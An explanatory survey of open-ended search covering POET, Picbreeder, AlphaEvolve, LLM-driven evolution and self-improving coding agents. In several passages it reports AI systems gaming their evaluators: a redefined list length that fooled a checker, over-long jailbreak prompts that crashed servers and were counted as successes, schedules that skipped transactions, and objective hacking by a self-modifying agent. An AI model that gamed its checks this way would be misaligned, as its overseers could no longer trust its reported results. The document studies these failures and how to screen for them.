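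### Comparisons with direct training and a planned curriculum

Wang and colleagues tried to train new agents directly on courses that POET had created and solved, using the same training method. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. Many of the agents walked up to the first serious obstacle and stopped, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling.

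The experiments also included a curriculum that began with flat ground and gradually made the obstacles larger until they matched the target course. This often worked at the easiest of three difficulty levels but failed at the two harder ones. Without transfers, POET itself solved no course at the hardest level in three runs.

These results show that POET can produce abilities that the other two methods miss, but the comparison favours POET in two ways. The researchers chose the targets from courses that POET had already solved, which leaves out any it created but failed to solve. They also gave the other methods only as much training as went into the target's direct line of ancestors, including transfers, and not as much as the whole run used, although nobody knows before a run which line will succeed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a particular target,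 so a designer who needs an agent for one specific course may never get it.

### Enhanced POET

The first version of POET described each course by a few numbers, such as the width of its gaps, and used the same numbers to judge whether a course was new. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) instead judges this by how the agents perform. It treats all very low scores on a course as equal, and all very high scores as equal, then ranks all current and past agents by score and rescales the ranks to run from −0.5 to 0.5. Two courses are similar if the agents rank in a similar order on both.

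Suppose three agents rank A, B, C from best to worst on one course, which gives them the values 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A course that looks completely different but produces the same ranking is at distance 0, so it adds no novelty. A course that reverses the ranking is at distance √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. Because the measure compares only rankings, the designer no longer has to list the features that make courses different. On the original obstacles, this measure led to courses as varied and difficult as before, but needed about 82% more computation.

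Stricter tests for transfers saved about 20% of the computation. The researchers also used a small evolving network to set the height of the ground at each position, so courses could have almost any shape.

To check whether the system kept innovating, Wang and colleagues counted the new courses that it created and eventually solved. A course counted only if it was neither too hard nor too easy when judged against every agent produced so far. In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In the enhanced version, it was still rising at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. They attribute the original's plateau to its limited set of obstacles. This is plausible, but the enhanced version changed the obstacles, the novelty measure and the transfer rule together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

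### What the designer of POET still fixes

POET generates its own problems, but only within a space that its designers defined. The first version had five obstacle settings, each with a maximum. Gaps started at a width of up to 0.8 and changed by 0.4 at a time, so they could reach the limit of 10 after 23 mutations. The enhanced version removed the fixed list of obstacles, but every problem was still a strip of ground to cross from left to right. Wang and colleagues expect even this version to run out of new courses that the robot can physically cross.

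The designers also set the score limits for which courses enter and which may reproduce. These limits affect the search's direction as well as its pace, because they measure difficulty through one particular reward. If an agent could cross a course only with a lot of motor effort, that course would score lower than one that needed less, and might be excluded.

POET never changes the robot's body, which limits how wide a gap any agent can jump. Wang and colleagues suggest evolving the body and the reward as well. Even then, POET would have no test for whether a new problem was worth solving. A later system, OMNI, uses a language model for this.

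### Language models as opponents

In newer systems, language models write the competing programs. Foundation Model Self-Play (2025) used them to write strategies for two-player games, such as one between a pursuer and an evader. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to the programming game Core War. Its name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species must keep adapting just to keep their place among competitors that are adapting too.

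Digital Red Queen starts with one program. In each round, a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes and edits programs to find one that does well against all the previous champions together. The winner joins the list of opponents for the next round, and earlier champions never change. Within each round, the system uses MAP-Elites to keep programs that behave differently from one another.

The score rewards programs for surviving and for disabling others. In a battle between two programs, the system awards two points evenly over time, splitting them equally among the programs still running. If one program disables the other halfway through, it finishes with 1.5 points and its opponent with 0.5.

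As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues ran a separate search against each of 294 programs written by people. Of the human programs, 96.3% lost to or drew with at least one evolved program. But each evolved program beat or drew with only 27.9% of them on average, which suggests that most evolved programs had specialised in defeating the one opponent they evolved against.

The researchers then ran the full method from 96 different starting programs and tested the champions against 317 human-written programs that had not been opponents during the search. On average, later champions beat or drew with more of them. One evolved program, which the researchers chose as an example of strong performance, beat 80% and drew with another 4%.

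The champions of different runs also became more alike in how they performed against the human-written programs, although their code stayed just as varied. Kumar and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that the runs were converging on one general-purpose way of playing. The effect is weak and appears only in statistics across many runs. Such convergence would suit a designer who wants a reliable program more than one who hopes that changing opponents will keep producing new kinds of behaviour.

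The designer can adjust how many past champions each new program faces. Raising this number from one to ten reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles among the champions by 77%. But when programs face every past champion, the newest is one of two opponents in the second round and one of ten in the tenth, so the task changes less each time. Cartlidge warned of the same problem with the Hall of Fame. Average performance against the human-written programs improved at every history length the researchers tried, even when programs faced only the latest champion.

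## Who decides what counts as interesting?

POET can check whether a course is too hard or too easy for its agents, but not whether the course is interesting. People judge this easily, even when they couldn't write a formula for it. In interactive evolution, a person's choices replace the fitness function. The program displays some candidates, the user picks the ones they like, and the program breeds from those. Richard Dawkins introduced the idea with his biomorphs.

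Users of this method typically get bored after 10 to 20 generations, which is often too few to produce anything notable. As remedies, Lehman mentions training a model to predict what the user would choose or dividing the breeding among many people.

### Picbreeder

Picbreeder, a website that opened in August 2007, let users share the work of breeding pictures (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, *Picbreeder*, 2011). A small neural network drew each picture by computing the brightness or colour of each point from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. NEAT, the method from the maze experiments, evolved the networks. Users saw 15 pictures at a time, chose one or more as parents, and repeated this until they had a picture to publish. Other users could then branch the published picture by evolving a copy of it further.

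Branching let pictures evolve for many more generations than one user would have the patience for. The average published picture came from a session of 20 generations, but its full ancestry spanned 151 generations. By August 2010 the site held more than 7,500 pictures, including recognisable faces, animals and landscapes.

The site had no overall goal, but a few people's tastes strongly influenced it. The ten users who published the most, about 2% of registered users, published more than half of the top-rated pictures. Ratings were a useful but incomplete guide to which pictures were worth breeding. A top-rated picture had 0.37 top-rated children on average, compared with 0.09 for pictures in general. But most top-rated pictures had parents that were not top-rated, so breeding only from top-rated pictures would have prevented most of the later ones.

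### Turning the pictures into targets

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested what happens when a search targets a picture that Picbreeder users found without a shared goal. They chose six such pictures and tried to evolve each one again with Picbreeder's own algorithm and encoding, but replaced the user with a score for resemblance to the target. The score compared the brightness of every pixel and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. They increased the population from 15 to 150 and ran each search 20 times, for up to 30,000 generations.

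| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations, successful runs | Generations on Picbreeder | Average connections, successful runs | Connections on Picbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

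Woolley and Stanley tested whether the score was a bad measure of resemblance by giving the search the correct wiring for the simple pattern. The search then only had to adjust five connection weights, and it succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. They argue that a more accurate score would have made things worse, because it would more heavily penalise stepping stones that look unlike the final picture. On Picbreeder, the eye's ancestors looked nothing like an eye for about the first seven generations, and the skull's included a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

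The experiment is good evidence that selecting for resemblance was a misleading way to search for these pictures, because the same algorithm had already produced them. It doesn't show that people could find a picture chosen in advance more easily. Woolley and Stanley say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to evolve the skull again from scratch.

The generation counts also make Picbreeder look more efficient than it was. The 74 generations for the skull include only its direct ancestors, but users ran more than 140,000 generations across the site and saw about two million pictures. One failed run tested 4.5 million pictures. The two searches were roughly comparable in size, but the users' search produced thousands of pictures that somebody wanted to keep.

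Woolley and Stanley also conclude that pursuing a target damages the network inside a successful candidate, because a similarity score rewards small local repairs that each add a little more structure. This may be right, but their results suggest that the extra connections in the simple pictures may also come partly from thousands of generations of mutation, which the originals never went through. The final networks they show have between 15 and 34 connections whatever the target, including failed skulls with about half as many connections as the original.

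### The same picture from two different networks

Targets are sometimes easier to reach. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, calculates how each weight affects the error and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used it to copy the Picbreeder skull. They rearranged the original network into layers without changing what it computed, then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, until its picture looked identical to the skull.

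They then drew each neuron's activity as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, whereas in the copy it appeared only in the final output, after 12 layers without it. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing one in the copy produced meaningless distortions.

Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internal structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, such as drawing each side of the face, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. They call the opposite a unified factored representation. The difference matters for evolution because mutations change the weights. A search can build more easily on a network whose mutants are skulls with new expressions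 than on one whose mutants are smears.

The skull's ancestry suggests how its network became so orderly. Symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, before there was any face, and later pictures inherited it. The copy never went through a stage in which symmetry was valued for its own sake.

The study examined three pictures, including a butterfly and an apple. They are enough to prove that two networks can behave identically and still differ greatly inside, in which case any score based only on output would be the same for both. But three pictures are too few to show how common the difference is, especially since the researchers picked well-known successes from thousands. The study also can't isolate the cause, because humans selected the Picbreeder networks, which started small and used few connections, and none of this was true of the copies.

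Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same fault. Part of their evidence is that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 could do both. Such an error fits their hypothesis but doesn't reveal the model's internal structure.

Later experiments help separate the possible causes. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network and retrained the other weights by gradient descent, which restored some of the symmetrical features. In other tests, they removed duplicate neurons and varied only the number of layers. They then disturbed one weight at a time and measured the share of weights for which a vision-language model still recognised the object. That share peaked at a particular depth for each picture. Wiring and depth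 therefore explain part of the difference, regardless of who selects the pictures.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) produced more orderly networks without evolution. They trained a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and penalised the first when its activity was hard to compress. A network trained this way to draw the butterfly had visibly more regular features. The method also helped a small network learn modular division, reaching 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps in the median case. Kumar and colleagues had hinted that such order might require open-ended search, and this result makes that less likely.

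An orderly network also seems to lose less when it learns something new. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly trained networks to change one part of a picture, for example to open and close the skull's mouth. After 30 rounds, the Picbreeder networks still drew the rest of the picture well, while networks trained by gradient descent had visibly degraded. When the change was an X across one side of the skull, all the networks degraded badly. The experiment shows a practical consequence of the difference between the networks, but it adds no new cases because it used the same three Picbreeder pictures.

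### Replacing the user with a model

Picbreeder needed hundreds of volunteers. A designer who can't recruit that many can train a model on fewer human judgements, or use a general-purpose model already trained on human writing and pictures.

*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) learns a measure of diversity from people's judgements. This measure outperformed those learned without human feedback and did about as well as hand-made ones. It also substantially increased the variety of pictures from a text-to-image system. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) asks people questions, fits a behaviour descriptor to their answers and passes it to MAP-Elites. Judged by people's preferences, the resulting archives were more diverse than those from a descriptor learned from data alone. Under both methods, the designer chooses whom to ask instead of listing the features that matter.

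*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) replaces the people with a language model. The designer describes in ordinary words what makes a text good and how texts should differ. The model then writes variations on existing texts and rates how good they are and how they differ. In tests on creative writing, the method filled more of the chosen range with good texts than searches without quality-diversity did. Human readers' ratings agreed reasonably well with the model's.

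*OMNI* (2023) applies the same idea to choosing tasks for a learning agent. Testing whether a task is learnable is not enough, because an agent might be able to learn endless trivial variations, such as pushing a box one centimetre further each time. OMNI therefore also asks a large model which tasks are interesting. *OMNI* argues that the model has absorbed human notions of what is worthwhile from its training data, even though nobody can define them precisely.

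In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a model also writes the tasks, including the code for each environment, using a few related earlier tasks as input. The system then retrieves a fixed number of the most similar tasks from the archive, and a model judges whether the new task is interesting by comparison, for example because it is surprising or worthwhile. The designers added this check because a model can't process the whole archive at once, and because judging an idea is often easier than producing a good one. A near-copy could still pass if the system failed to retrieve the original.

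*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) presents ASAL, which uses a vision-language model to evaluate videos of simulated worlds. ASAL can search for a world that matches a written description, a world that keeps producing new sights, or a set of worlds that differ from each other. It found previously unseen lifelike forms in Lenia, a world of smoothly changing patterns, and in Boids, a simulation of flocking.

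The first kind of search has a target, so it can fail in the same ways as any other search with a target. In the other two, a change counts as new only if the model detects it. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives models even more of the designer's role. A user normally writes the descriptions for ASAL, but in this version a second model, Gemma 3, proposes each new target.

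### Can a model stand in for human interest?

OMNI's argument from training data is plausible, but the data reflect what people have already found interesting, so they may be a poor guide to something with no precedent. The people who bred the skull's ancestors liked a crescent and a dish before anyone knew those shapes would lead to a skull.

Agreement with human raters is also weaker evidence of a model's reliability than it seems, because a search favors whatever the model scores highly. Suppose a model wrongly gives one text in a thousand a high score. A random sample of 200 texts has an 82% chance of containing no such errors, so the model would seem reliable. A search that generates 100,000 texts would produce about 100 such errors and might breed from them.

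*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran et al., 2026) tested model judges more directly by rebuilding Picbreeder with vision-language models as its users. In most runs, the model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model chose which pictures to branch, selected parents for 20 generations and published the result. Fresh copies of the model then rated the published pictures. The instructions described the site but set no goal. Each run had 2,000 sessions, with six runs per setting.

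They compared the archives using four measures:

- Recall is how closely the archive's best matches resemble 1,824 common objects.
- Visual coverage is how widely the pictures spread in an image model's internal space.
- Semantic coverage is the same for one-sentence captions of the pictures.
- Tree balance is how evenly the family tree of published pictures branches.

Higher scores are better on the first three measures. A high tree balance isn't good in itself, because random choice gives every option the same chance and so produces the most balanced tree.

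| Who chose | Recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| One model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| One model, a quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| One model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

The model produced more recognisable pictures than random choice did, but hardly more variety. Its archives contained dozens of near-copies of the same few shapes, such as foxes and fishbones. It kept branching from the same pictures even when random choices replaced all its selections within sessions. A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse and focused more narrowly on perfecting particular pictures. Showing the model more of its history did not reliably help. With ten earlier steps in view, several runs produced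 huge numbers of soda cans seen from above.

Part of the gap may come from comparing one model with hundreds of people. Earle and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving the model, at the start of each session, a personality from a list that another model had written. A list of ten personalities didn't help. With one that was written to like the colour of terracotta, the model filled part of the archive with nearly identical red squares. With a list of 1,000, the archive came close to the human one on visual coverage and slightly exceeded it on semantic coverage.

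That last result is less impressive than it looks. Between 10% and 20% of the pictures in these archives were busy, mostly grey patterns that people could not interpret. Earle and colleagues liken them to adversarial images, pictures in which a model detects something people don't see. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the captions on which the semantic score was based. If it mistook a meaningless pattern for something new, the pattern could be selected and then raise the score. No people rated the archives, and the researchers suggest that future studies use human judges.

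People's pictures also changed more than the models' did from one publication to the next. One human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. A model's line passed through an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament before reaching a car. Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the study, says in its summary, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, that models notice interesting accidents too but are more likely to get stuck on them.

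The same summary describes a skull image that the models evolved. When the researchers disturbed its network, the image changed more smoothly than the skull from a network trained by gradient descent, but less cleanly than the one people had bred. This is only one image, but it suggests that a search without a target can produce a fairly orderly network even when a model chooses what to select.

Other researchers have kept people as the judges. *Limbomorphs* (2026) describes Gifbreeder, a website that adds time to the inputs of Picbreeder's networks so that users can breed short animations.

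## What changes when language models write the variations?

Gifbreeder's users judge animations that random mutation has produced. Many recent systems instead use a language model to write new candidates and a conventional program to score them. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which evolves computer code (Novikov, Vũ et al., *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

### The AlphaEvolve loop

The user provides a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores. The starting program can be very crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

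1. Draw a parent program from a database, along with some other stored programs to serve as examples.
2. Put their code and scores into a prompt, together with instructions and any background the user has supplied.
3. Ask a language model for changes to the parent. The model usually answers with passages to find and the text that should replace them.
4. Apply the changes and run the evaluator on the new program.
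5. Store the new program and its scores in the database.

AlphaEvolve's database combines ideas from MAP-Elites with islands, which are separate populations that occasionally exchange programs. To save computing time, the evaluator can start with easy tests and run the harder ones only on programs that do well. Google offers AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists the language models, the database and the component that writes the prompts among the parts the service supplies. The user typically supplies the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

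A language model trained on human code tends to propose changes that a programmer might try, while random mutation mostly breaks code. In one run, AlphaEvolve replaced a standard training method called Adam with its close relative AdamW and added the extra setting that AdamW uses to the list of values to test. Random edits would almost never make both changes together.

A language model that writes the variations adds its own bias to the search. In the biomorph simulations described earlier, a design that mutation produced often could beat a fitter one that it produced rarely. With a language model, familiar programming ideas presumably turn up often.

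### An exact result

Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square grids of numbers) by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen published a method in 1969 that takes 49. For 56 years, nobody found a method that took fewer, worked for real or complex numbers, and could be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 for complex matrices. Applied repeatedly to 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, it takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

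Anyone can check this result without trusting AlphaEvolve's score. Multiplying out the 48 products gives 4,096 coefficients, and each must exactly match the definition of matrix multiplication. The evaluator also rounded every number in a candidate method to the nearest multiple of 0.5, so a method that was only approximately right could not pass.

AlphaEvolve found the method by evolving a program that searches for such methods. The winning program was 15 mutations away from a standard one. Each program's score depended on the smallest number of multiplications it reached and on the share of its random starts that reached that number. Including that share let selection favour a program that reached 49 more reliably, even before any program had reached 48.

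### Steering with the prompt

The prompt gives the designer a second way to steer the search. In the matrix search, Novikov and colleagues used it to ask the model in plain English for methods with coefficients close to whole or half numbers, and the evaluator's rounding penalised methods without them. When they left problem-specific context out of the prompt, the search did worse on both tasks they tried.

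The prompt influences which candidates appear, but the evaluator still determines which of them reproduce. A program that ignores the instructions can become a parent if it scores well. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues encountered this limit in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026). They used OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve, to find programs that fill a grid with as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine crossings. When some candidates relied too heavily on random search, the researchers explicitly discouraged such changes.

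The search settled three previously open cases. In one, other researchers had already shown that an 11 × 21 grid could hold no more than 116 ones, and the search found a valid grid with 116. Two of the seven programs that reached the best possible result did little more than print a finished grid. That was enough for the proof, but a designer who wanted a general method would have counted those two as failures.

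A prompt can also have effects its designer didn't intend. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve a program that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. Late in the search, the best programs contained obscure comments about "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators". The researchers suspect these came from one of their prompts, which had asked the model for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of.

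AlphaEvolve can also evolve part of the prompt, using instructions that the language model suggests. This improved results in the matrix search, but it gives the model some of the designer's control over the search through the prompt.

### Loopholes that a programmer might find

Knowledge of human code also makes new kinds of exploits easy to find. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports on 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but in one participant's experiment it wrote a new type of list that redefined "length", so an evaluator that checked the answer's length would get a false value.

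Before a run began, a critique agent scanned the set-up for patterns that had led to reward hacking in earlier experiments. Users could also try the program and evaluator in a short test and look at pictures of the results. These checks took far less time and computation than a full run, which can take days and thousands of language model calls.

The checks caught common faults, but the critique agent worked from a list of known exploits, and a long search could find new ones. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Users therefore tended to start an exploratory run, watch it, and restart it with a modified score.

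Some restarts had causes other than exploits. One participant wanted to cut a set of edges with the fewest possible hyperplanes (flat surfaces in many dimensions). Counting hyperplanes gave the search too little guidance, so the participant considered giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges, but cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a large penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones. The participants often worked out what to reward only after seeing what an earlier score had produced.

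The study describes reward hacks as common but doesn't report how often they occurred, and its evidence on the critique agent is also qualitative. Google DeepMind ran the study on its own product, though it had little reason to exaggerate the problem of reward hacking.

### Progress on the score and progress on new data

Noise in a score can mislead a search even when the score has no loopholes. Kramár and colleagues evolved probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input. Their search generated about 2,500 probe architectures and scored each by its rates of false alarms and missed attacks on validation data. On separate test data, the probes improved less than their validation scores had suggested.

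The researchers attribute much of an early jump in the score to luck. Each probe's training starts from random values, and some happen to give better results on the chosen measure. If 2,500 equally good probes are each scored with some random error, the top scorer will appear about 3.5 standard deviations better than it is. Averaging four training runs per probe would halve that overestimate, and the researchers did use several runs to reduce the noise.

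The search still produced a useful probe. Its weighted error on the test data was 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for an attention probe, the type the search started from. The best hand-designed probes did about as well.

The table compares the final evolved probe with the attention probe. The averages hide some losses on kinds of data not included in the score.

| Test data | Error measured | Attention probe | Evolved probe |
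|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in very long prompts | Missed attacks | 87.9% | 4.8% |
| Very long harmless prompts (not in the score) | False alarms | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Known jailbreaks (not in the score) | Missed attacks | 2.4% | 11.3% |

Jailbreaks are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. On another set of jailbreaks, written by a language model, the evolved probe missed fewer attacks than the attention probe, so leaving something out of the score did not always worsen performance on it.

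In a related search for better jailbreaks, AlphaEvolve exploited the evaluator by producing prompts so long that they crashed the servers. The evaluator counted each missing reply as a success until Kramár and colleagues changed it to count them as failures. They recommend starting with a small run, checking measures that the search does not optimise, and correcting the set-up before starting a larger run.

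### How one false score takes over the parents

How quickly an exploit spreads depends on how the system picks parents. Under the official settings given in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), OpenEvolve picks a parent from the top fifth of the population 70% of the time, and each island holds at most five programs. If the rule applies within each island, the top fifth is a single program, so one exploit can be the parent 70% of the time there. The top scorers also spread to neighbouring islands after every 50 new programs.

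Under this rule, the false score doesn't have to be large, because only its rank matters. The exploit can also spread through the prompts. When its code appears as an example, the language model may copy the exploit into a descendant of a program that didn't contain it.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which many distinct programs shared one exploit. The task was to schedule 300 database transactions so that they finished quickly, but the evaluator did not check that a schedule included them all. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates received the score it produced.

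### Screening candidates before they reproduce

Ishibashi and colleagues' system, Vesper, tries to stop exploits from becoming parents. After the evaluator scores a program, a second AI agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the score. Vesper excludes any program that the second agent flags.

They tested Vesper on the standard problem of placing 26 circles in a unit square without overlap to maximize the sum of their radii. The best human result was 2.6340 and AlphaEvolve's was 2.6358. Every setting had two runs and a budget of 40 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In each cell of the table, the first figure comes from agents that could look up earlier results and the second from agents that could not.

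| Model and set-up | Programs per run | Share flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model, screened | 568 / 338 | 16.6% / 7.8% | 2.63110 / 2.63599 |
| Stronger model, unscreened | 742 / 452 | – | 2.63599 / 2.63599 |
| Weaker model, screened | 87 / 101 | 0% / 0% | 2.61232 / 2.62721 |
| Weaker model, unscreened | 90 / 110 | – | 2.63598 / 2.63586 |

Without screening, the stronger model's runs reported impossible top scores, above 10 billion. Screening removed such scores, but the best valid score was never higher with screening than without it. The paper's text says that screening improved the stronger model's results, but the table does not support this. The reviews also used tokens, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs.

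Screening may be more useful on problems where the best possible score is unknown. Here the researchers could discard any score above 3 in the unscreened runs as false. Without such a cutoff, a false score that was only slightly too high could pass as a discovery.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but they compared only two models on one problem, which is weak evidence of a general trend. The weaker model was also the reviewer in every run, and it flagged none of its own programs. But its unscreened runs produced no impossible top scores either, so the difference between the two models is probably real.

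### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve changes a program while the system that proposes the changes stays the same. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues evolved the proposing system itself. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a coding benchmark.

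Each candidate is a coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives the model instructions and tools. A parent reviews records of its benchmark results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code. The system then tests the copy and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, a minimal criterion like those described earlier.

Every agent in the archive has some chance of becoming a parent, and that chance rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. If the rule were the score divided by one plus the number of children, an agent that scored 30% and had no children would be three times as likely to be chosen as one that scored 50% and had four.

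After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of fixes to real software, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The search used the same benchmark to choose the parents and to measure the gain, so some of the improvement could be luck of the kind seen in the probe search. But the agents' new features also helped with other models and benchmarks, which luck would not explain. Zhang and colleagues also report a case of objective hacking, in which an agent improved its measured result without fixing the underlying problem.

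This design assumes that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. That is plausible when the agent's tasks and its self-improvement both involve coding. But an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not necessarily get better at editing its own code, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents* (2026). The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses a handwritten procedure, which the agents cannot alter, to turn test results into an instruction for the next change.

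A hyperagent combines the agent that does the task and the agent that proposes changes in one program, so that both can change.

| | Candidates may rewrite | Stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a program | Evaluator and main search procedure |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own tools and working methods | Language model, benchmark, archive rules, choice of parents, procedure for proposing changes |
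| Hyperagents | The agent's tools and working methods, and the procedure for proposing changes | Language model, evaluation and, in the main experiments, choice of parents |

On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although they were not designed specifically for coding. They did significantly better than earlier self-improving systems at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots. They also added features such as a lasting memory and a record of past performance. Hyperagents that evolved on paper review and robot reward design were then good at producing agents that grade mathematics, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part of the hyperagent that proposes changes. The researchers say these results do not show unlimited or accelerating self-improvement.

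### How much does selection contribute?

A language model can write a good program without seeing any parent programs. In independent sampling, the model writes many programs from the task description alone, and the designer keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. Because no program builds on another, comparing this method with evolution shows how much inheritance adds.

Novikov and colleagues made a similar comparison by giving the model the same starting program every time. This version did worse than the full system on both test tasks. Later researchers asked whether such comparisons give both methods the same resources.

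In *Evolution or Illusion?* (September 2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues compare ways of dividing a budget between more runs and longer runs. They ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks, for 200 rounds per run. On one task, the system that ranked last with a single run per system ranked first with 40. Sometimes new runs would have provided any gain from extra rounds while using less of the budget. The study includes independent sampling only as a reference line.

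Their October paper compares evolution with independent sampling on equal budgets. Researchers usually let both methods generate the same number of programs, but an evolutionary prompt also contains the parent and other stored programs. Each new program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens under evolution and 4,000 to 6,000 under independent sampling, so the same budget allows nearly six times as many attempts with sampling.

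The ratios in the table are evolution's best score divided by sampling's best score at equal cost, so 1.05 means evolution scored 5% higher. Each range covers the three evolutionary systems. The October paper tested only some of the tasks with the second and third models.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | – |
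| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | – |
| Planning data transfers | 0.99–1.05 | – | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | – | 1.15–1.25 |
| Serving language models | 1.00 | – | 1.06–1.15 |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution had a large advantage only on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues suggest that this problem rewards a long series of small improvements. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution did much better on planning data transfers, so the task alone doesn't determine the advantage.

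According to the abstract, evolution's advantage largely vanishes once costs are matched and exploits removed. Removing the exploits made much more difference than matching the costs. With GPT-5 mini, the average ratio was 1.09 when both methods produced the same number of programs and 1.07 when they cost the same. But excluding schedules that left out transactions cut one system's ratio from 5.06 to 1.02. That system's best program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions.

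The comparison may understate evolution's advantage. It ended when the independent samples ran out, about a fifth of the way through the evolutionary searches. By then, the evolutionary scores were still rising, while the sampling scores had almost levelled off on most tasks.

An advantage of 1% to 4% over sampling is small, but it could determine whether a result sets a record. In circle packing, AlphaEvolve beat the best human result by less than 0.1%. Designers seeking a new record therefore have more reason to use evolution than those who need only a good solution, for whom sampling may be enough.

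The evidence from self-improving agents is also mixed. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a greedy version of the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 39.7% on SWE-bench, achieving about two-thirds of the full system's gain. The same survey reports that SICA, a self-improving agent that Zhang and colleagues class as hill-climbing, rose from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench problems. Direct comparison with the Darwin Gödel Machine is unreliable because the problems differed, but large gains evidently do not require an archive designed for open-ended search.

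Some selection may also now happen during the variation step. Vesper's agents run and debug their programs before submitting them. With the same model and number of tokens, unscreened Vesper reached 2.636 on circle packing with about 450 programs, while OpenEvolve reached 2.541 with about 1,500. The two systems differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the agents' testing.

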